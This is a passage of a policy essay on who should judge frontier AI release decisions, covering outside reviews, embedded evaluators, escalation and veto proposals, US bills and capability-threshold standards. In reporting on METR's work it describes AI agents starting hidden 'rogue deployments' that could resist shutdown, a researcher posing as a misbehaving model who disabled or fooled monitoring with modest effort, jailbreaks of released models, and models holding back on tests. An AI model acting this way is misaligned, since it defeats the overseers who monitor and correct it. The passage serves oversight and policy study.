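The "highly capable" condition is much harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ties it to the threshold for automated research. Either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to run at double its previous pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic decides whether either has happened. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, so the policy did not require METR's review of the February report.

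This leaves a large gap for the middle view. A determination that a model falls below a threshold is the one that most needs an outside check, because it lets the company go ahead without the stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, it also exempts the company from a mandatory review.

Anthropic narrowed the gap somewhat in April 2026, when it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August report. He thought that it should at least do so next time.

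### One assessment across four developers

METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR asked what the AI agents working inside these companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts would get past the companies' safeguards.

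The main danger METR considered was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without the knowledge or permission of any human. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

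Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, acting as a misbehaving model, tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

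A reviewer of a company's argument needs the company to have written one, and can easily end up considering only the evidence the company chose. METR avoided this problem, which the Anthropic reviews could not, by choosing its own questions and asking them of four competitors. It also argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at release. METR could warn that the danger was growing, but no release depended on its findings, and none of the four companies had to strengthen its monitoring in response.

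### Whether published disagreement changes decisions

The gpt-oss review is the best evidence that outside review can influence a decision. Reviewers gave OpenAI specific advice while it was still running its experiment, and OpenAI changed the work on which it based its judgement of the risk. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI reports only that its method changed, not its conclusion.

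The Opus 4.6 reviews are the main evidence against this view. METR twice criticised Anthropic's use of a small staff survey to rule out dangerous abilities, and the second time it found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic revised some of its text and kept the model on sale. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic had little reason to withdraw anything. METR has a category for objections serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion. It did not use it in any of the three published reviews, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to such an objection.

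Review can also penalise companies for being open about their reasoning. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had written down its argument and let METR question it. A developer that publishes two vague paragraphs gives a reviewer much less to criticise. If customers and journalists notice only the criticism, companies may write less. A legal duty on every frontier developer to undergo audits would reduce this problem, but voluntary review cannot.

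Supporters of review can reply that it is also useful to people other than the developer's executives. If Anthropic's board had to consider another model based on another staff survey, directors could use METR's review to ask whether the lowest answer was still "below 50%" and who had contacted the employees who gave worrying answers. A court deciding whether a company had been careless could compare the company's reasoning with the objections it had received. A large customer could refuse to buy without an audit. None of them would have to understand the model as well as the developer does, because the reviewer would already have identified the weak points.

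This is a good argument for reviewing the developer's reasoning as well as testing its model, since a director or judge could do much less with a bare score. It is less convincing as an argument that review is enough. A board can help only if it receives the review before the release and is willing to use it, and the threat of liability and lost sales still protects third parties only weakly.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that its safety recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. It suggests that in the shorter run, independent bodies might review those arguments under voluntary arrangements. One reason it gives is that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

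## The case for giving evaluators formal power over release

An outside reviewer who finds a developer's reasoning inadequate can publish the criticism, but the developer can still release the model. Some researchers therefore want a serious finding to trigger a procedure that the developer has agreed to in advance and cannot abandon.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), most of whom belong to the AI policy research organisation GovAI, consider four ways of handling a serious finding from an embedded assessment. The developer can have no formal procedure, or its contract with the evaluators can provide for escalating the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body.

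When a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, METR had no formal escalation procedure, as far as its public report shows. Anthropic still repaired one fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But that repair delayed no product. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold could prevent a launch, and the developer's goodwill is then a much weaker guarantee that it will act.

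### A named officer, then the board

Charnock and colleagues want developers to start with a named officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Evaluators would send their findings and recommendations to this officer, who would be formally accountable for reviewing them and overseeing the response. The company would then publish which recommendations it will adopt and when, explain why it declined the others, and later report on its progress. The evaluators would publish their own detailed report at least every three months.

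In the example of the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, the officer would have to see the result and answer for the company's response. If the evaluators had recommended stronger safeguards and the company declined to adopt them, it would have to explain why in public, but it could still release the model on 1 March.

The officer is a weak check because the company employs them. Charnock and colleagues accept that the officer may play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to act on one when doing so would be expensive. At Anthropic, the officer has also shared in making threshold determinations, and so would be responding to an objection to their own judgement. The case for this arrangement is that it is cheap, fits into existing companies, and stops a finding from staying with the team whose work the evaluators criticised. Charnock and colleagues therefore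 treat the officer as a starting point and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body.

At OpenAI, that body would be the board's Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The step could matter a great deal at OpenAI, because only its directors can overrule executives who want to go ahead with a release.

Directors may still defer to those executives, who know the product better and control most of what the board hears. OpenAI's directors have an unusual duty that should make this less likely. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they let the company become a public benefit corporation. Under the one the group considers most important, directors making safety and security decisions must consider only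 OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could not properly weigh lost revenue against an evaluator's warning, but could still disagree with the evaluator and sincerely believe that a prompt release serves the mission.

Charnock and colleagues call the choice of criteria for escalation an important question but do not examine it. If the evaluators alone decide what counts as "serious or unresolved", they can summon the board whenever they like, and directors may stop listening. If the developer decides, it can keep a finding from the board by calling it minor. One workable rule would be to send a case to the board whenever the evaluators and the developer disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This would cover the laboratory example without requiring anyone to judge how serious a finding is, but it would miss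 serious findings that do not concern a threshold, such as a gap in the company's monitoring.

Evaluators also have to know when a concern is unresolved. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who visit only occasionally may not learn until the next visit whether the developer has acted. This is one reason they want evaluators to be present continuously, as resident inspectors are at American nuclear plants.

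### Escalation to a government body

Charnock and colleagues suggest that if the board also fails to act, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a relevant government body. The contract would name the body beforehand, define how serious a case must be, and list the information that the evaluators must still leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting this route to particularly serious cases, such as a possible violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. They do not include it in their starting package and expect it to follow as embedded assessments mature.

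The laboratory example would probably not qualify, because a disputed reading of twenty test problems is neither a crime nor an imminent threat, even if the evaluator is right about the threshold. The finding would then go no further than the board.

Charnock and colleagues think it may be hard to establish a way for evaluators to escalate concerns to government while assessments remain voluntary, because a developer could avoid the legal and reputational risk by not inviting evaluators in. This is a serious difficulty, but an agreed reporting route may be less threatening to developers than it seems. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve individual evaluators' rights as whistleblowers, so a company that hosts evaluators would already face some chance that one of them reports a grave danger to the authorities. With an agreed route, the company would know who would receive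 the report and what it could contain.

A government report could force a developer to act only if the agency receiving it could require fixes or hold back a model. Charnock and colleagues say only that government bodies "may" have such powers.

### A right to delay

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how evaluators could use a right to delay a release. The AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to find an attack that got past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack. But the institute could not properly test the final version, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

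With a right to delay, the institute could have objected when it found the weakness. OpenAI would have repaired the safeguards and delayed the release for an agreed period while the experts attacked the repaired version. If the safeguards held or the period ran out, the decision would have returned to OpenAI. The original attack took six hours, so a second attempt would probably have taken days rather than months.

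OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish their findings, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable, since a published weakness helps attackers until the developer repairs it. The same reasoning supports giving evaluators a right to delay release, because customers and other people also bear the risk until someone has checked the repair.

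Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for repairs and later assess whether the developer has made them, but they do not propose a right to delay the release based on the result. One reason may be how supporters have presented outside testing. AI companies, experts and the Trump administration have all promoted it as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). Apollo has likewise argued that evaluators can study a model during training without holding up its release. These assurances help evaluators win access, and a right to delay would contradict them.

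Developers would mainly object that a delay of a few weeks can cost them a great deal of money when a rival is about to launch, and that evaluators bear none of that cost. A fixed limit on the delay would partly address this, since an evaluator could not hold a model indefinitely by asking for one more test. Evaluators who already work inside the company could also start before the launch date is near, so some releases would need no delay. The competitive objection would remain as long as a developer's rivals had not accepted the same rule.

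### A veto

At the highest stage of Charnock and colleagues' procedure, a government body receives a report, but the evaluators themselves cannot veto a release.

Others have argued, though only in outline, for something closer to a veto. Jackson objected to leaving the GPT-6.1 Astra decision with OpenAI, and Anthropic has suggested that third parties judge every developer's safety arguments. Anthropic's idea would amount to a veto if developers had to wait for the third party's acceptance before releasing a model.

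If release required an evaluator's approval, the developer would submit its test results and its argument that the safeguards suffice. The evaluator could accept the argument, reject it or ask for more evidence, and the developer could not release the model until the evaluator accepted. A milder rule would let the developer proceed unless the evaluator objected by a certain date. If an evaluator was too short of staff to respond in time, the stricter rule would block the release and the milder one would allow it.

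Current tests are a weak basis for either rule, because a single choice about which successes to count, as in METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, could decide whether a product is released. A veto would also give developers that pick their own evaluators a much stronger reason to pick friendly ones. Someone other than the developer would need to appoint evaluators before they could safely hold a veto.

Supporters can reply that a wrongful release may do harm that nobody can undo, whereas a wrongful veto keeps a useful product off the market only until someone corrects the error. This reply is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the company cannot withdraw them afterwards. A veto that applied only to publishing weights would be easier to defend than one over every new version of ChatGPT.

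### What Amodei and Altman pledged

So far, developers have offered evaluators more access but none of these powers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would verify that it followed its stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe a plan in which an outside team would have ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to security, but it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The same month, Anthropic announced an arrangement with Faculty, which is part of Accenture.

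Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

These pledges matter because an evaluator who cannot see the evidence has little to escalate. But an evaluator with the same access as an ordinary employee has no more influence over a release than that employee does.

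OpenAI had tried a smaller version that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI-issued devices off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own. OpenAI later said it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, as CNA also reported.

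### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining a model's internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) notes that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

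The evaluators work under rather different terms. The terms in the table come from Transluce's and Apollo's announcements and from OpenAI's post, much of which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Task | Length and access | Publication | Escalation, and view of release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring records, within an agreed scope; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's general protocol on oversight and disputes |
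| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion | One training run in the first phase; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI's general protocol on publication | OpenAI's general protocol on oversight and disputes |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | Its own report, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee; direct access to the committee in disputes; 2027 follow-up to cover how results inform releases |
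| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | OpenAI's general protocol on oversight and disputes |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant every such request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with the evaluator. Transluce may at least report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

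The limits on interviewing staff have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators are missing.

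Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026). If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a test before a launch, for example, Apollo would have to find other proof or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

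In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine also objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators may investigate.

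Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, and he thought the partners credible. But he concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge and that none of the four tasks covers what he sees as an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. Amodei had described this job in September. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. He had asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

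OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

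The lack of common standards explains why OpenAI would begin with pilots, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier. The terms have improved in one respect since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own authority. Apollo and Transluce may now tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

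Transluce has come closest to formal power over a release, through its access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Disputes about access, redactions and other conditions go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version and anything about internal-only models. But the published terms do not require the committee's directors to reply to an adverse finding or to hold a release while they consider it.

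The first pilot will also do little to show how much such a finding affects a release decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the agreements and weeks before Transluce's team was due to start. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks after the pilot, in early 2027. OpenAI says it will then share information on how evaluation results inform its release decisions, although the two organisations have not settled the details.

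## The case for a public authority as the decider

Evaluators such as Transluce and Apollo have rights at OpenAI under contracts that OpenAI chose to sign. Some critics object to this arrangement because a company and its chosen evaluators would still decide how much risk everyone else must bear. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough.'"

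Supporters of a public authority argue from legitimacy. People who are endangered by a release but are not customers cannot take their business elsewhere, but they can vote, and governments are supposed to act for them. Better testing would not answer this argument, because a test might show how likely severe harm is but not whether the public should accept that risk in return for a more useful product. An evaluator has no more right to make that choice than the developer has. The argument is weaker across borders, since a pathogen made with the model's help would also kill people who have no vote in the country that approved the model.

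Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty, but they do not go so far as to give the decision to a single agency. They do not count industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

Another argument for a public authority is consistency. Newman and colleagues found that companies' frameworks differ in their scope, their methods and the risks they list, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company but not at another. OpenAI's baseline for biological threats, for example, is the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's tools instead could conclude that the imagined model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems added little, because rival models already did nearly as well. Each release would then make the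 next one look safer. A single authority could apply the same baseline to every company.

### Third Way's proposal for mandatory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that every company releasing a frontier model in the United States first submit it for review. The reviewers would assess whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

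Sexton offers two ways to organise this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could both test the models and decide. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims and, by extension, govern release. The developers would pay the auditors.

Decisions to block or release a model would be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible". Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model before the public, and the reviewers would consult agencies that hold classified information. Sexton does not say how many days a review may take or whether a model could go on sale if the reviewers missed their deadline, though these details would largely determine how much power the reviewers had.

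He denies that his plan would give the government a standing veto, arguing that "that is already the status quo". In his account, the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export control directives. His main evidence is the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026.

### How the government reviewed models in 2026

Developers could already submit models to CAISI voluntarily before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, that federal agencies use to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may then give the government access for up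 to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The order gives the government no veto and expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An adverse result could not force a developer to delay, and the benchmarks would not cover a worrying result in biology. Developers get few rights in return. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that agencies will share results only "as appropriate", that the order sets no deadlines for their replies, and that a developer has little ability to challenge a designation.

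On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

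The government's own testing before the launch does not seem to have prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats the safeguards. According to Sexton, another company then found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the testing. He cites a Wall Street Journal article that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials.

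Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. As far as it knew, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check.

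The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Sexton complains that the administration never explained its decision or said what had made the model safe. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

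Sexton is therefore right that the executive can take a model off the market within hours, but "standing veto" overstates this power. No developer needed permission to launch, and the government stopped Fable 5 only after it was on sale. The directive also applied only to foreign nationals, so a company able to verify its users' nationality might have kept its American customers. The government showed that it could recall a model, but nobody has tested the limits of that power in court. Anthropic had to act on an outside finding the same day, although there was no agreed procedure for checking the finding.

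### What Congress has proposed

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals are before Congress, and they differ in how closely they match this process.

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would leave the ordinary release decision with the developer. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they review test results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation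 licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property.

If a verifier concluded from the fourteen solved problems that the developer's safeguards against biological misuse were too weak, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing how it would make the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion, but it could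 still release the model on 1 March.

Only a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" could lead to a halt. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the verifier would have to refer such a finding to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consider the finding but could decide whether to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

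Sexton mainly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone, in government or outside it, to ask before launch whether a model should be blocked. He is right, and the omission matters because, as in the laboratory example, a model that helps novices make a weapon may be dangerous for years without any particular attack being imminent. Even Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the private-verifier model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies close gaps earlier.

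Two Senate proposals would involve the government more directly in testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the first in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and bar developers from deploying their systems unless they take part. Release would therefore depend on submitting to evaluation, not directly on the result. A year later, the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

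The second was still a draft, and the senators negotiating it had published no text by 14 September 2026. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' reporting that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests. Of the three, only this one would clearly let the federal government stop an ordinary launch because it judged the model unsafe.

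Other bills would restrict AI without making release depend on evaluation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a proposed permanent ban on "superintelligence".

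Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws and would require audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress convenes in January must start again. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most legislation needs, and Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, can veto whatever passes. His administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as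 the White House Accord.

### China's filing system

Chinese officials can already keep some generative AI services from the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. The company can carry out the assessment itself, but officials decide whether to accept the filing.

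China's system is evidence that a government can review AI services before launch without halting the industry, since Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models under it. But the system is mainly concerned with content, especially politically forbidden content, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It is therefore weak evidence that a state can judge catastrophic risk, and better evidence that whoever controls a review process also chooses its purpose.

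### Whether a public authority could do the job

Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically and wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The funding gap may be the easier problem to fix, since the British institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows that a government body can test models well. Private verifiers would add capacity, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would still need people who could tell a sound referral from a mistaken one.

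Private verifiers risk capture because the companies they judge would pay them. To discourage leniency, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

Officials can also come under industry influence, and the Commerce Secretary has no licence that could be revoked. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation may find nothing, but Lutnick is the official who would decide on emergency orders under the bill.

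The most serious objection to a public authority is that it could misuse its power for political ends, and the main example is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four months later the government suspended Fable 5 over a single jailbreak report. Sexton, who considers GPT-5.5 similarly capable, asks whether a similar report about OpenAI's model would have brought the same order. This weakens the argument that a public authority would be more consistent, because a single authority can treat two companies less equally than they would be treated under separate private frameworks.

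Supporters can reply that the government did all this without a licensing law, and that a good statute would constrain it. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. Each order would need stated reasons and an expiry date, and a judge could review it. That would improve on the June directive, which gave no details, although an administration determined to act might cite a different national security ground. A statute also does less to prevent the opposite abuse, in which officials approve a dangerous model because they favour its maker or dismiss the risk. A developer has every reason to challenge a refusal in court, but the people endangered by an approval may not know about it.

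Developers object most strongly to the delay. Frontier models appear every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Sexton proposes a time limit, and the executive order's 30 days show that a short review is at least conceivable. But as with an evaluator's veto, an understaffed agency could still block releases by missing the deadline, unless the law let a model go on sale when time ran out.

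## Proving a threshold was crossed or ruling it out

The developer, evaluator or government agency that decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Under the rule-out standard, the model is treated as having crossed the threshold unless the developer can show that it is below it, so inconclusive evidence counts as a crossing. Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, the threshold applies only if there is positive evidence that the model has reached it, so inconclusive evidence does not count as a crossing.

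The choice of standard determines how strong an outside finding must be before it counts. In the example of the model that solved fourteen of twenty laboratory problems, the developer's staff suspected that the problems resembled published exercises. Under the rule-out standard, the staff would have to go beyond suspicion and show, perhaps with new problems, that the model could not help a novice make a weapon. Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, the evaluator would have to show that the model had not simply memorised the exercises.

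### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any test, that a new model has crossed a threshold. The test flags 70% of models that have crossed and 10% of models that have not. Of 100 such models, 20 have crossed, and the test flags 14 of them and misses 6. The other 80 have not crossed, and the test wrongly flags 8 and clears 72. A flagged model has therefore crossed in 14 of 22 cases, or about 64%. A cleared model has crossed in 6 of 78 cases, or about 7.7%.

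Suppose that a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, safeguards are worth applying when 50 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51, about 2%. Both test results leave p above 2%, so a developer using this standard would apply safeguards after either one, while a developer that requires 90% confidence of a crossing would apply them after neither. Both could have skipped the test, because neither result would change their decisions.

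The table compares the cost of three rules for the 100 models, counting needless safeguards on one model as one unit.

| Rule | Crossed models without safeguards | Models with needless safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards unless the chance of crossing is below 2% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Apply safeguards only to models the test flags | 6 | 8 | 308 |
| Apply safeguards only at 90% confidence of crossing | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |

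These totals depend on how bad a missed crossing is compared with needless safeguards. If it were less than 12 times as bad, dropping the safeguards after a negative result would be better. Demanding 90% confidence makes sense only if needless safeguards are nine times as bad as a missed crossing. A developer might believe that if the threshold required it to stop all work and the possible harm were modest, but it is hard to believe when the threshold concerns weapons that could kill thousands of people.

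A more accurate test would make the result matter again. For a negative result to lower the chance that a model has crossed the threshold to 2%, the test would have to catch about 93% of the models that had crossed. For a positive result to raise that chance to 90%, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the models that had not crossed, instead of 10%. Repeating the test could also help, since three independent negative results would lower the chance below 1%. But the results are not independent if the testers use the same poor prompts each time or the model holds back each time.

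The starting estimate also matters. If the chance of crossing was only 5% before the test, one negative result would lower it to about 1.7%, and the developer could rule out a crossing. The same negative result could therefore be enough to clear last year's model but not this year's, if this year's model started with a higher estimate.

Developers do not publish such calculations. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall" but gives no figure for either. Recall is the share of models over the threshold that a test flags, which is 70% in the example. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold, which is 64%.

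### What the frameworks require

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, explained in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment why most tests are better at ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold than at proving that it has. The ideal experiment would compare novices trying to build a weapon with and without the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers set easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may still be a poor adviser. Karnofsky suggests that companies leave a buffer by applying safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

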